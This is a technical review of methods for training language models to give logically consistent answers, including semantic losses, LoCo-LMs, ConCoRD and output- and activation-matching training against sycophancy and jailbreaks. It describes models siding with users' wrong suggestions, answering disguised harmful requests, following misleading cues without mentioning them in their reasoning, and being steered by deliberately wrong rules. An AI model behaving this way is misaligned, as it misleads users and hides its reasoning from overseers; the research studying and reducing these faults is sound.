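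Four other ways of turning the rule into a loss failed similarly. Li, Liu and colleagues' own method gives each way of satisfying the rule a weight, which training adjusts separately for different inputs. It recognised 97.7% of the sixes, with an overall accuracy of 98.8%. So the rule contained enough information to teach the network about sixes, and the earlier failures came from how it was turned into a loss. The problem persists, and *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes it as most serious when most of the training signal comes from rules rather than labelled examples.

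Calanzone and colleagues partly avoid the shortcut by adding the known truth value of the premise to the rule. If a database lists "a daffodil is a flower" as true, the rule allows only the combination in which both statements are true. The loss at 0.6 and 0.1 becomes −ln(0.6 × 0.1) = 2.81, and lowering *a* now increases it. But as they point out, this amounts to ordinary training on pairs of true facts. Logic supplies the label for the conclusion, so the database doesn't need to contain it. The fix therefore works only where someone already knows whether the premise is true.

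### LoCo-LMs against an external solver

The main experiments used BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts about animals and plants, along with 2,224 general rules such as "birds are animals." The training set has 1,072 facts about seven subjects, including the albatross and the daffodil, and the test set has 12,636 facts about 85 others. Calanzone and colleagues trained the model on the premises of the rules and held back facts that appear only as conclusions, so the model had to infer those from the rules.

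The established alternative to fine-tuning is to leave the model unchanged and repair its answers afterwards. According to *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), the original BeliefBank system stored a model's answers and used a solver to flip the ones that clashed with the rest. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) presents ConCoRD, which replaces BeliefBank's hand-written rules with a second language model that predicts which answers imply or contradict each other.

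Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to "a sparrow is a bird" and 0.4 to "a sparrow has feet", and the second model assigns probability 0.95 to the first statement implying the second. ConCoRD scores each combination of answers by multiplying the odds of the accepted statements, then multiplies by 0.05 if the combination breaks the implication. (This leaves out a setting that controls how much weight each model gets.) Accepting both statements scores 9 × 0.67 = 6, accepting only the first scores 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, and rejecting both scores 1. The solver therefore changes the answer about feet to yes.

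Like the semantic loss, the solver can satisfy implications by rejecting a true belief. If the belief implies many statements and the model wrongly rejects a few of them, rejecting the belief can give the highest score. Mitchell and colleagues added a term that favours accepting both sides of an implication over the other ways of satisfying it, and this consistently improved the results.

For the comparison, Calanzone and colleagues used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. They scored answers on facts with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that are accepted. Macaw-Large alone scored 0.81, ConCoRD 0.91 and LoCo-Macaw 0.96. In the same order, their answers were consistent with 83%, 91% and 99% of the implications whose premise they accepted. LoCo-Macaw also ran faster than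 ConCoRD, taking 2,405 seconds instead of 3,669, because it applies the logical rules only during training.

The comparison between LoCo-Macaw and ConCoRD wasn't quite equal, because LoCo-Macaw was trained on the labelled facts and the correct rules, while ConCoRD used the facts only to tune a few settings and had to predict the rules. Calanzone and colleagues also suspect that LoCo-Macaw did well because the test subjects closely resemble the training subjects.

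Ordinary fine-tuning on the same premises, without the rules, gave an F1 of only 0.03. About 90% of the facts are false, and the model learned to answer "false" to almost everything. It still respected 72% of the implications whose premise it accepted, so a model can get a tolerable consistency score while giving almost useless answers. Rules help most when labelled facts are scarce. Adding labelled conclusions closed the gap between the two methods. With a random 75% of all the training facts, ordinary fine-tuning had an F1 of 0.97 and LoCo-Macaw 0.95, and both respected 98% of implications.

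### What the training cost

Calanzone and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B, a model about nine times larger, on different sets of rules. The table shows the model's results on the BeliefBank test set, averaged over four pairs of answer words such as "yes" and "no". The contrapositive column covers the "if not Q then not P" versions of the rules. The negation column gives the share of claims for which the model gave opposite answers to the claim and its negation.

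| Training of Llama 2 7B | Facts (F1) | Implication | Contrapositive | Negation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 52.30 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on facts | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 116.85 |
| Negation rule only | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 62.21 |
| Implication rule only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 67.15 |
| All rules | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 62.23 |

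Training on all the rules at once worked best overall, raising the average of the consistency and fact scores from 0.41 to 0.80. Without this training, the model scored 0.59 when it reasoned step by step, and Llama 2 70B, which is ten times larger, scored 0.55.

Training on implication alone gave nearly perfect scores for facts and implication, but the model then gave the same answer to a claim and its negation 99% of the time. Adding the negation rule to the training fixed this but made the model less accurate than training on implication alone, lowering the F1 on facts from 0.98 to 0.75.

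The negation-only model has a different weakness, which is that its negation score depends on the answer words. The score averaged 0.48 across four pairs of answer words, but it was 0.92 with "true" and "false", 1.00 with "yes" and "no", 0.01 with "correct" and "incorrect", and 0.00 with "right" and "wrong". Training used only two pairs, presumably the first two, so the model seems to have learned what to do with particular words rather than anything about negation. The model trained on all the rules was much steadier, scoring 0.76 or above with every pair. But its negation score on the training subjects dropped from 0.85 to 0.57 when the prompt included two solved examples.

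Fine-tuning on all the rules raised perplexity from 52.30 to 62.23, which means that the probability the model gave to the next token of ordinary text fell by about 16% on (geometric) average. Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't harm fluency. That is fair compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which more than doubled perplexity, but not compared with the model before fine-tuning.

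They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on all the rules, and its average score rose from 0.52 to 0.78. They list its perplexity as 78.22 both before and after training. Training changed many of its answers, so its weights must have changed, and its perplexity is very unlikely to have stayed the same to two decimal places. The second figure most likely also belongs to the untrained model. Without a reliable perplexity figure for Llama 3.1, the only evidence on fluency comes from Llama 2.

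Calanzone and colleagues measured ordinary performance only by perplexity. They ran no general benchmark such as MMLU, so their results don't show whether LoCo-LMs got worse at mathematics, coding or following instructions. They also tested no fine-tuned model with more than 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models of late 2026 have.

One of the two tests of how the training generalises to other data used ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Llama 2 was trained on rules about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested on 432 narrower ones. Its F1 on facts rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and its implication score from 0.41 to 0.80. But its score on the contrapositive, one of the rules the training was meant to enforce, fell from 0.84 to 0.59. The untrained model got most of these facts wrong, so much of its 0.84 was probably agreement among wrong answers.

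EntailmentBank consists of short school-science proofs containing 2,635 statements, all treated as true. The implication-only model, trained on BeliefBank, respected about 98% of the steps in these proofs. But when asked to answer "yes" or "no", it answered "yes" 2,557 times, never answered "no", and gave an invalid answer the other 78 times. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The model trained on all the rules did sometimes answer "no", but its verdicts depended heavily on the answer wording. It accepted 2,079 of the statements with "yes" and "no" but only 874 with "true" and "false".

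### Where the claim of no lost accuracy comes from

Before LoCo-LMs, *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) claimed that logical losses needn't make BERT, an early language model, less accurate at natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

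Contradiction should be symmetric: if sentence P contradicts H, then H contradicts P. The loss derived from this rule is |log c(P,H) − log c(H,P)|, where *c* is the probability the model assigns to "contradiction". Other losses came from rules that link three sentences, for example that if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. These losses need no labels, so training could include 100,000 unlabelled pairs and 100,000 unlabelled triples of image captions alongside the usual labelled examples.

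Adding the logical losses hardly changed accuracy. After training on all the labelled data, BERT scored 90.3% and 84.0% on two standard test sets without them, and 90.2% and 84.2% with them. Consistency with the symmetry rule improved a lot. In one training run, when the original model labelled a pair a contradiction in at least one order, it gave a different label in the other order about 60% of the time. Training with the logical losses reduced this to about 24%.

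Much of the improvement on the triples, however, came from the model making fewer claims. Li, Gupta and colleagues measured the share of all triples that break a rule and the share that break it among triples where the rule's premises hold. For the rule about P, H and Z above, the first share fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, but the second fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%. These figures imply that the premises held in about 3.6% of triples before training and about 0.4% afterwards, so the model broke the rule less often mainly because the rule applied to fewer triples.

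The model predicted "neutral" instead. The number of caption pairs it called neutral in both orders rose from 39,231 to 73,425 out of 100,000. Many of these answers may be right, since captions drawn at random usually neither entail nor contradict each other, but there were no labels to check them against. The standard test sets have equal numbers of the three labels, and Li, Gupta and colleagues doubt that these sets can measure performance on the vast range of unrelated sentences. They also warn that without any labelled examples, training on the logical losses can push every prediction to "neutral". Their claim that the method preserves accuracy therefore depends on including labelled examples in the training, and they tested it only on the kind of data those examples came from.

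Newer evidence supports a modest version of the claim. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested the semantic loss on 18 tasks with rules written by language models. When the written rule was equivalent to the correct one, the average change in F1 ranged from about zero to +0.02, depending on which model wrote the rule. The gains were concentrated in tasks whose rules narrow the answer most, such as sudoku, where F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15. All these tasks involve predicting a fixed set of values, so they are closer to Li, Liu and colleagues' digit tasks than to open conversation.

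### Attempts since LoCo-LMs

*On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning* (Deshmukh and Gupta, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a semantic loss is essential. Deshmukh and Gupta fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 270M to decide whether one thing causes another through a chain of causes. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered "yes" to every question and was right 27.7% of the time. Fine-tuning with their semantic loss instead gave 70.4% accuracy.

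That isn't much of an achievement, because the untrained model scored 70.1% and a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 72%. Their most striking result, a rise from 1.96% to 97.9% on branching chains, also came from answering "no" almost every time. The trained model answered "yes" to only 17 of the 10,000 questions, and always answering "no" would have scored 98.04%. It is also unclear what logic contributed, because on this task their semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, which ordinary fine-tuning already minimises.

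*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) studies models that apply a rule correctly but fail when it is rewritten in an equivalent form. After training on examples and preferences, a model could be right every time on the original rules but only 32.7% of the time on versions rewritten using De Morgan's laws (for instance, "not both A and B" as "not A or not B"). A further training stage that enforces agreement between equivalent versions raised accuracy on such rewrites from 74.1% to 99.9%. But it also made the model less likely to change its answers when the rules changed in ways that should have altered them. Training for agreement therefore needs a safeguard against this, such as the stage the paper adds next, which rewards answers that a checker confirms.

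The work above concerns short answers. A longer passage has too many possible outputs to compute the semantic loss exactly, so *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) approximates it over texts close to one the model has produced. The method made GPT-2's writing less toxic, which is a simpler requirement than keeping all the claims in an essay consistent with each other.

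### Rules with exceptions

Calanzone and colleagues illustrate their method with the rule that if an albatross is a bird, it can fly. They hope a model trained on this rule will infer that a cockerel can fly too. Cockerels can fly short distances, but the same inference would be wrong for penguins, which are also among the BeliefBank test subjects.

Suppose a model correctly gives 0.95 to "a penguin is a bird" and 0.05 to "a penguin can fly". The rule then holds with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, and the loss is 2.33, about five times the loss in the first daffodil example. The loss grows as the model becomes more confident in these two correct answers. At these values the two slopes are equal in size, so training pushes the model equally towards denying that penguins are birds and towards accepting that they fly.

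Adding the fact that the premise is true blocks the shortcut in the daffodil example but makes the problem worse for penguins. The database lists penguins as birds, so the model can reduce the loss only by learning that penguins can fly. Calanzone and colleagues say their method assumes correct rules and that training on wrong ones can harm both consistency and fluency. They also point out that someone could deliberately use wrong rules to steer a model towards false conclusions. They didn't measure how much harm a given share of wrong rules would do.

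ConCoRD provides some indirect evidence. Mitchell and colleagues ran its solver on Macaw-Large with BeliefBank's own rules instead of guessed relations. Consistency rose slightly, from 0.920 to 0.934, but F1 on facts fell from 0.914 to 0.862, which was still above the untouched model's 0.831. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that guessing the relations and discarding the doubtful ones may work better than rigidly following rules fixed in advance. Exceptions to the rules are a plausible reason, though the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

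The semantic loss accepts any formula like "if something is a bird and not a penguin, it can fly", so it could handle penguins. Someone would then have to add the other exceptions to the rule, such as ostriches, kiwis and birds with broken wings.

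## Training activations to match across prompts

The semantic loss trains a model's answers and changes its hidden states only as a by-product. A more direct approach applies the loss to the hidden states. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, October 2025) compares this approach with training only on outputs, using four open Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and a larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

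Their experiment tests invariance, not implication. Each training example pairs a clean prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", with a wrapped prompt that adds text that should make no difference, as in "I think it's 5. What is 2+2?" The training pushes the model to react to both in the same way. It includes no rule about which claims follow from which, so a perfectly invariant model could still accept both a claim and its negation.

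Irpan and colleagues used the method against two faults. Models tend to go along with whatever the user seems to believe (sycophancy), and they comply with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) after refusing the same requests in plain form.

### Matching the output and matching the activations

The output method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. The model first answers the clean prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning then teaches it to give that same answer, word for word, to the wrapped prompt. If the answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

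L_BCT = −Σ_t log p(y_t | wrapped prompt, y₁ … y_{t−1})

BCT needs no answer key, because the targets are the model's own answers to the clean questions. So if the model gets a clean question wrong, BCT trains it to repeat the mistake.

Chua and colleagues used BCT to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on prompts in which the user suggests an answer. On new tasks, such suggestions led the model to a particular wrong answer on 23% of questions before training and 3% after. For eight kinds of misleading cue not included in the training, the average fell from 43% to 27%. Fine-tuning only on prompts without cues lowered this average to 38%, so matching across prompts accounts for about 11 points of the 16-point drop. BCT did no better than this control when the cue was the order of two options, perhaps because such a prompt contains no extra text to ignore.

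Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares hidden states instead of words. Let h(ℓ, t) be the hidden state at layer ℓ for token t, θ₀ the model's weights before training and θ the weights that training adjusts. In the form given by Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, the loss for one pair is

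L_ACT = average over ℓ and t of ‖h_θ(ℓ, t; wrapped) − h_θ₀(ℓ, t; clean)‖²

The original model processes the clean prompt, and the model being trained processes the wrapped one. The loss is the squared distance between their hidden states, averaged over layers and tokens. The original model stays frozen because otherwise training could bring the loss to zero by making the hidden states the same for every prompt.

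The average covers only the tokens in the ending that the two prompts share. It excludes the added text because those tokens have no counterparts in the clean prompt to compare with. Tokens before the added text need no training to match, since a model of this kind reads from left to right and later text can't affect their hidden states. If the user's opinion comes first, as in the example above, the shared ending includes the whole question. If it comes last, the shared ending is only the few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn, which Imran and colleagues describe as the usual case in practice.

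Irpan and colleagues multiplied the ACT loss by 0.0001. The size of hidden states probably explains much of why the multiplier is so small. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the average length of residual-stream vectors in a 46-layer Gemma model grows from about 940 at the first layer to 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last. A 1% mismatch at layer 31 therefore has a length of 194 and a square of about 37,600. Multiplied by 0.0001, that becomes 3.8, about the size of an ordinary next-token loss (a perplexity of 45 corresponds to 3.8 per token). Squaring also makes the late layers dominate the loss. In this model, a 1% mismatch adds about 2,000 times as much at the last layer as at the first.

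### How much perfect matching could achieve

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 2B whether matching activations could help. They used activation patching, which records the model's hidden states on the clean prompt and copies them over the corresponding states while the model reads the wrapped prompt. Like steering, patching doesn't change the weights. Without it, the model avoided the user's suggested answer 49% of the time. Patching the prompts' shared ending at one layer raised this to 65%, and patching it at every layer raised it to 86%.

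That last figure is about the highest possible. A model that ignored suggestions would still pick the suggested answer whenever it made the same mistake on its own. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of ordinary MMLU questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options, so a wrong option chosen at random would match the model's own error about 13% of the time. A perfectly invariant model would therefore score about 87%.

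The result also follows partly from how these models work. Patching every layer replaces the last token's final vector with the one from the clean prompt. That vector alone determines the next token's probabilities, so the first token of the reply has exactly the probabilities it would have had after the clean prompt. Only later tokens could differ, because they can still draw on the added text through attention. The test therefore gives training a target, but little reason to think that training can reach it. Patching itself isn't useful as a product, because it requires the clean prompt, and anyone who has that prompt can give it to the model directly.

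### Sycophancy and exam scores

In their main experiments, Irpan and colleagues trained each model on science and reasoning questions in which the user also expressed a preference for a wrong answer. They updated only the attention parts of the network. They then tested the models on MMLU twice, with suggested answers in the prompts to measure sycophancy and without them to measure ordinary accuracy.

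| Model | Suggestion avoided, before (%) | ACT (%) | BCT (%) | MMLU, before (%) | ACT (%) | BCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

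Each figure has a margin of error of about one percentage point. The two methods did about equally well on the Gemma models, with gains of 11 to 15 points for ACT and 10 to 13 for BCT. If each Gemma model's ceiling is estimated the same way as Gemma 2 2B's ceiling of 87%, ACT closed 40 to 55% of the gap between the model's starting point and complete invariance. Training brought Gemma 2 2B to 64.0%, far below the 86% that patching reached.

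ACT did much worse on Gemini. Gemini avoided the suggestion only 0.7 points more often than before, which is within the margin of error, while its MMLU score fell by 2.5 points. Its errors on ordinary questions therefore rose by about a quarter, from 9.7% to 12.2%. Irpan and colleagues combine the two scores by taking their harmonic mean. On this measure, Gemini scored 0.881 with no training, 0.872 after ACT and 0.892 after BCT. Gemini had less sycophancy to remove, which limits what any method could gain. Still, it was the strongest model in the experiment and the one on which matching activations did more harm than good, which isn't encouraging for the still stronger models of late 2026.

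ACT's MMLU score was lower than BCT's on three of the five models. Averaged over all five, MMLU fell by 0.3 points under ACT and rose by 0.4 under BCT. These figures, reported by Irpan and colleagues, hardly support their claim that ACT tended to have smaller side effects on MMLU. The table also shows the best run from each method's search over training settings, so it probably overstates both methods' scores a little relative to the untrained models. And because the scores are net figures, they could hide questions that a model answered correctly before the training and incorrectly after it.

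Fine-tuning can lower accuracy far more than this. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers that the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo had written to the same questions, its MMLU score dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic. BCT differs only in using the model's own fresh answers, so those answers seem to have protected its accuracy. Results for DPO, the preference method, varied by model. On Gemma 2 2B it beat both consistency methods, avoiding 72.0% of suggestions with almost no loss on MMLU, but on Gemini it lowered the share avoided from 86.0% to 73.0%.

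Another test restricted ACT to the second half of the layers of Gemma 2 2B. The model then avoided the suggestion 60.0% of the time instead of 64.0%, but scored 60.0% on MMLU instead of 58.6%. Irpan and colleagues conclude that sycophancy doesn't arise only in the later layers. Training fewer layers may also reduce sycophancy less while doing less harm to accuracy, though the difference on MMLU is within the margin of error.

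Chua and colleagues picked the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right, because they wanted their model to disregard suggestions rather than learn that suggestions are wrong. Irpan and colleagues used only wrong suggestions in training, so their model could have learned to avoid whatever the user proposes. Such a model would do well on their test but serve a user badly when the user is right, and the scores can't show whether this happened.

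### Refusing harmful requests

For the second fault, the training set contained 830 to 1,330 harmful requests, depending on the model. The model refused each one when it was stated plainly but answered it when it was disguised. Irpan and colleagues then measured how often the trained models complied with disguised harmful requests from two other collections, and how often they answered harmless requests from two more. The table gives the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

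| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Harmful requests answered (%) | Benign requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 93.8 |
| ACT | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| BCT | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6 | 75.7 |
| DPO | 5.8 | 73.8 |
| Fine-tuning on Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses | 12.6 | 85.1 |

ACT removed about a third of the successful attacks and BCT removed nine tenths, but BCT also reduced the share of harmless requests that Gemini answered from 93.8% to 75.5%. The harmless requests in these tests all look harmful, so the drop doesn't show how often Gemini would refuse everyday questions. The two collections of harmless requests are also small, with 86 and 105 prompts. After ACT, Gemini answered 88.3% of them, with a margin of error from 81.8% to 94.2%, which includes the untrained model's score. The range for BCT is 66.5% to 83.8%, which doesn't include that score.

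Irpan and colleagues describe ACT as having virtually no effect on benign refusals. That holds for the four Gemma models, on which the average share of benign requests answered changed by about two points at most, usually upwards. ACT was much more effective on the older models, cutting successful attacks by 59% on Gemma 2 2B and 67% on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 18% and 28% on the two Gemma 3 models. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT trains a model to be more cautious than BCT does about classifying requests as unsafe, so it misses many unsafe requests but seldom mistakes a harmless request for an unsafe one.

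The gap between the methods on Gemini depends partly on which runs Irpan and colleagues reported. They chose the run with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on separate validation sets, which for BCT was an aggressive one. Other BCT settings improved safety less and harmed helpfulness less. The last row of the table weakens the case for consistency training in general. Training on an older model's responses, without matching the model's own behaviour across prompts, stopped far more attacks than ACT and reduced helpfulness far less than BCT. On exams, the stale answers did the damage, but they came from a much older model than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

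The scores measure only whether a model refused or complied, not how good its answer was. Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the responses. On borderline cases that Irpan and colleagues labelled themselves, its classifications matched their labels 91% of the time for harmful requests and 79% for benign ones.

### Agreement inside and agreement outside

ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts on Gemma 3 4B, which avoided 73.3% of suggestions after ACT and 74.0% after BCT, but they changed the model differently. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training the model with each method. BCT, which trains outputs to match, increased the distance between the hidden states. ACT, which trains hidden states to match, reduced that distance but barely changed the output loss.

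Of the results here, this one matters most for whether internal consistency carries over to answers. A developer who trained only on outputs would see the model's answers agree and might assume its internal states agreed too, when they had moved further apart. A developer who monitored only the hidden states could make the opposite mistake.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, adding variants that match attention patterns or the states inside each layer's small network. Their results support the separation, because training with one internal method also lowers the losses of the others, whereas BCT mostly lowers only its own.

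Several features of the two losses help explain how this can happen. One is that squared distance is a poor measure of how much a change in a hidden state affects the rest of the network. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that each layer rescales its input before using it, so the computation depends far more on a hidden state's direction than on its length. Suppose a hidden state has two components, (10, 0.1), and the model answers "yes" when the second is positive. Doubling the state to (20, 0.2) moves it a distance of about 10 but changes nothing after rescaling, while changing it to (10, −0.1) moves it only 0.2 and reverses the answer. Training could therefore remove most of a large distance that has no effect on the answer and leave the small difference that decides it.

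Matching outputs constrains hidden states only loosely. Logit margins of 10 and 15 both give the favoured answer a probability above 0.9999, so the output loss hardly distinguishes them, although the hidden states behind them may be far apart. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two models give exactly the same probabilities to every output, then under a mild condition their final representations must be the same up to a linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. This guarantee no longer holds if the probabilities are only nearly the same.

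Their proof constructs two models that both put almost all the probability on one output. The arrangement of the other outputs then barely affects the probabilities, so it can differ completely between the two models. The theorem shows that close agreement in outputs is, in general, weak evidence that internal states agree. It doesn't predict what Irpan and colleagues saw, because it compares two models on the same inputs rather than one model on two prompts.

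ACT improved the model's answers even though it hardly changed the output loss. The model avoided the suggestion 11 points more often. The likely reason for the mismatch is that the output loss covers every word of the reply, so it stays high when the model gives the same final answer as before in different words. ACT seems to have made the choice of answer more consistent, but not the text around it. "Output agreement" in this experiment means agreement in wording, which is a stricter standard than a user would apply.

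The rise in distance under BCT may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If Irpan and colleagues tracked the ACT loss as defined above, they measured distance from the original model's hidden states. Any fine-tuning shifts those states somewhat, which alone would increase the distance. The trained model's own states for the two prompts could in principle still have moved closer together, and comparing them directly would show whether they did. The measurement also comes from a single 4-billion-parameter model and only the sycophancy task.

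However, the two methods did not appear to complement each other. When trained with both losses at once, Gemini answered 6.6% of harmful requests and 75.7% of benign ones, almost the same as with BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT overwhelmed ACT, which had a tiny weight, and that a better balance might help.

Output training can also make a misleading cue's influence harder for readers to notice, though internal measurements might expose it. On questions where such a cue still changed the model's answer after BCT, Imran and colleagues found that the trained models mentioned the cue in their reasoning less often than the original models did. BCT rewards replies that read as if the cue were absent, and a model can come closer to that by following the cue without mentioning it.

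### Consistent with what?

Both methods take the model's behaviour on the clean prompt as the standard. Irpan and colleagues point out that this assumes the model behaves well there, and that the same training could make a model consistently unsafe. To guard against this, they kept only harmful requests that the model already refused when asked plainly. Filtering the requests, choosing the clean prompts and deciding how to wrap them all require human judgement, so the method is less automatic than it may seem from its use of the model's own answers.

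They also warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant text might learn to ignore too much. Their tests would catch only some of this, because MMLU questions are short and share the multiple-choice format of the sycophancy training. A model could keep its MMLU score while becoming less attentive to details in a long document or a complicated instruction. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses from output training in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. After this training against sycophancy, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, fell by 15 to 35 points on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. They didn't test ACT, so its effect on such tasks could be better or worse.

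Irpan and colleagues expected ACT either to be too difficult to train or to clearly outperform BCT, because it acts more directly on the model's workings. Neither happened, and they recommend BCT, which is also simpler to run because it doesn't need access to hidden states.

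## Later tests of consistency training: other layers, null results and reinforced faults

In June 2026, Gautam and colleagues introduced two variants of activation matching. One compares attention patterns, and the other compares the activations of the MLP, a small neural network within each layer. They also tested consistency training on faults other than sycophancy and jailbreaks. Matching activations almost eliminated one kind of sycophancy but made some other faults worse.

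### Two new places to match

The MLP expands each token's vector into a much longer one, whose entries act roughly as detectors for features of the text, and then compresses it again. MLP consistency training compares the long vectors. Let h be the vector that the original model computes for a token of the clean prompt, and h̃ the vector that the model in training computes for the same token of the wrapped prompt. The loss is

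L_MLP = average over layers and tokens of [1 − (h̃ · h) / (‖h̃‖ ‖h‖)]

The fraction is the cosine similarity, so this loss depends only on the vectors' directions, whereas the squared distance in ACT also depends on their lengths.

Attention consistency training compares attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones. The loss measures how much this division differs between the two prompts, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

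JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2 and KL(P‖M) = Σ P ln(P/M)

Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 1 and 0 in the clean prompt, but 0.6 and 0.4 in the wrapped one. The midpoint M is 0.8 and 0.2, the two KL terms are 0.223 and 0.105, and the divergence is 0.164. The divergence is zero when the weights match and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. The simpler KL(Q‖P) would be infinite here, because the second token has zero weight in the clean prompt but not in the wrapped one.

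Both methods adjust only the attention part of the network and leave the MLP weights fixed. Training can therefore make the MLP activations match only by changing the information that attention brings in.

A trial by Gautam and colleagues on Gemma 3 4B is weak evidence about which distance is better for matching MLP activations. Matching by cosine distance removed 87% of the model's sycophancy and matching by squared distance removed 69%, which seems to support the idea that direction matters more than length. But when they scaled the vectors to length 1 before taking the squared distance, training removed only 33%. The squared distance between vectors of length 1 is exactly twice their cosine distance, and two losses that differ by a constant factor should produce similar models. The numerical size of the losses therefore probably affected the results.

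### Sycophancy and ordinary accuracy

The table shows average results for five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The first two columns show how much more often, in percentage points, a model chose an answer when the user suggested it than when nobody did. The third shows how often the model took the user's side on a separate set of questions, many about opinions. A score of 50% in that column would mean no sycophancy.

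| Training | Pull of suggestion, MMLU | Pull of suggestion, other questions | Sides with user (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 28.9 | 90.3 | 68.2 |
| BCT (outputs) | 32.3 | 23.6 | 79.3 | 68.0 |
| ACT (residual stream) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 79.7 | 68.1 |
| Attention | 2.7 | 0.5 | 83.9 | 68.8 |
| MLP | 3.5 | 5.9 | 83.8 | 67.9 |

All three internal methods almost eliminated the pull of a suggested answer and hardly changed MMLU accuracy. BCT did little to reduce that pull and, for Qwen 3 8B on MMLU, increased it from 19.8 to 24.5 points.

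BCT's failure is surprising because it worked about as well as ACT on the Gemma models that Irpan and colleagues trained, after they searched for good training settings for each method. For every method, Gautam and colleagues trained a small set of weights in one pass over the same 4,000 prompts, which may have been too little for BCT. So the large gap in the table may reflect the training settings more than the choice of what to match.

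The improvement also carried over poorly to the third column, where the models still sided with the user about 80 to 84% of the time after internal training. BCT's average in that column is lower mostly because of one model, Gemma 3 27B, which dropped from 91.7% to 46.2%.

Gautam and colleagues also tested the trained models on arithmetic, common sense and factual questions, and found that average scores fell by at most 1.3 points. For the two Gemma models, however, the scores reported after all eight training runs match the untrained scores to three decimal places. Training had changed these models' answers elsewhere, so the researchers probably tested the untrained models by mistake. The Llama and Qwen scores vary as expected.

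Attention matching was the most effective of the new methods against jailbreaks, but it also did the most damage. In one test, it cut the share of harmful requests that Gemma 3 27B answered from 49% to 24%. The same training raised Qwen 3 4B's share from at most 6% in each of three tests to between 22% and 27%. Only 65 prompts were suitable for training Qwen 3 4B, because it already refused nearly everything.

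### Where matching activations failed

In one of the new faults, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model tended to answer as a person such as Hitler or Gandhi when the prompt contained harmless biographical facts about them. Given 32 facts about a harmful figure, it adopted the identity in 93% of answers, and its views on power scored 11 out of 100 for acceptability. For benign figures, it adopted the identity in 97% of answers, and its views scored 90.

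Gautam and colleagues trained the model to answer as it would without the biographical facts. The training used only facts about Hitler, but both BCT and MLP matching stopped the model from adopting any of the 44 identities. After BCT, it scored 100 for all figures. After MLP matching, it scored 100 for harmful figures but only 60 for benign ones, down from 90. They conclude that the model had lost the ability to use biographical context constructively.

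The scores are odd, since all 20 benign figures got exactly 60 and all 24 harmful ones got exactly 100. A model that ignored the facts should score the same for both groups. The language model that graded the answers may be partly responsible, and each score is based on only two questions with three answers each.

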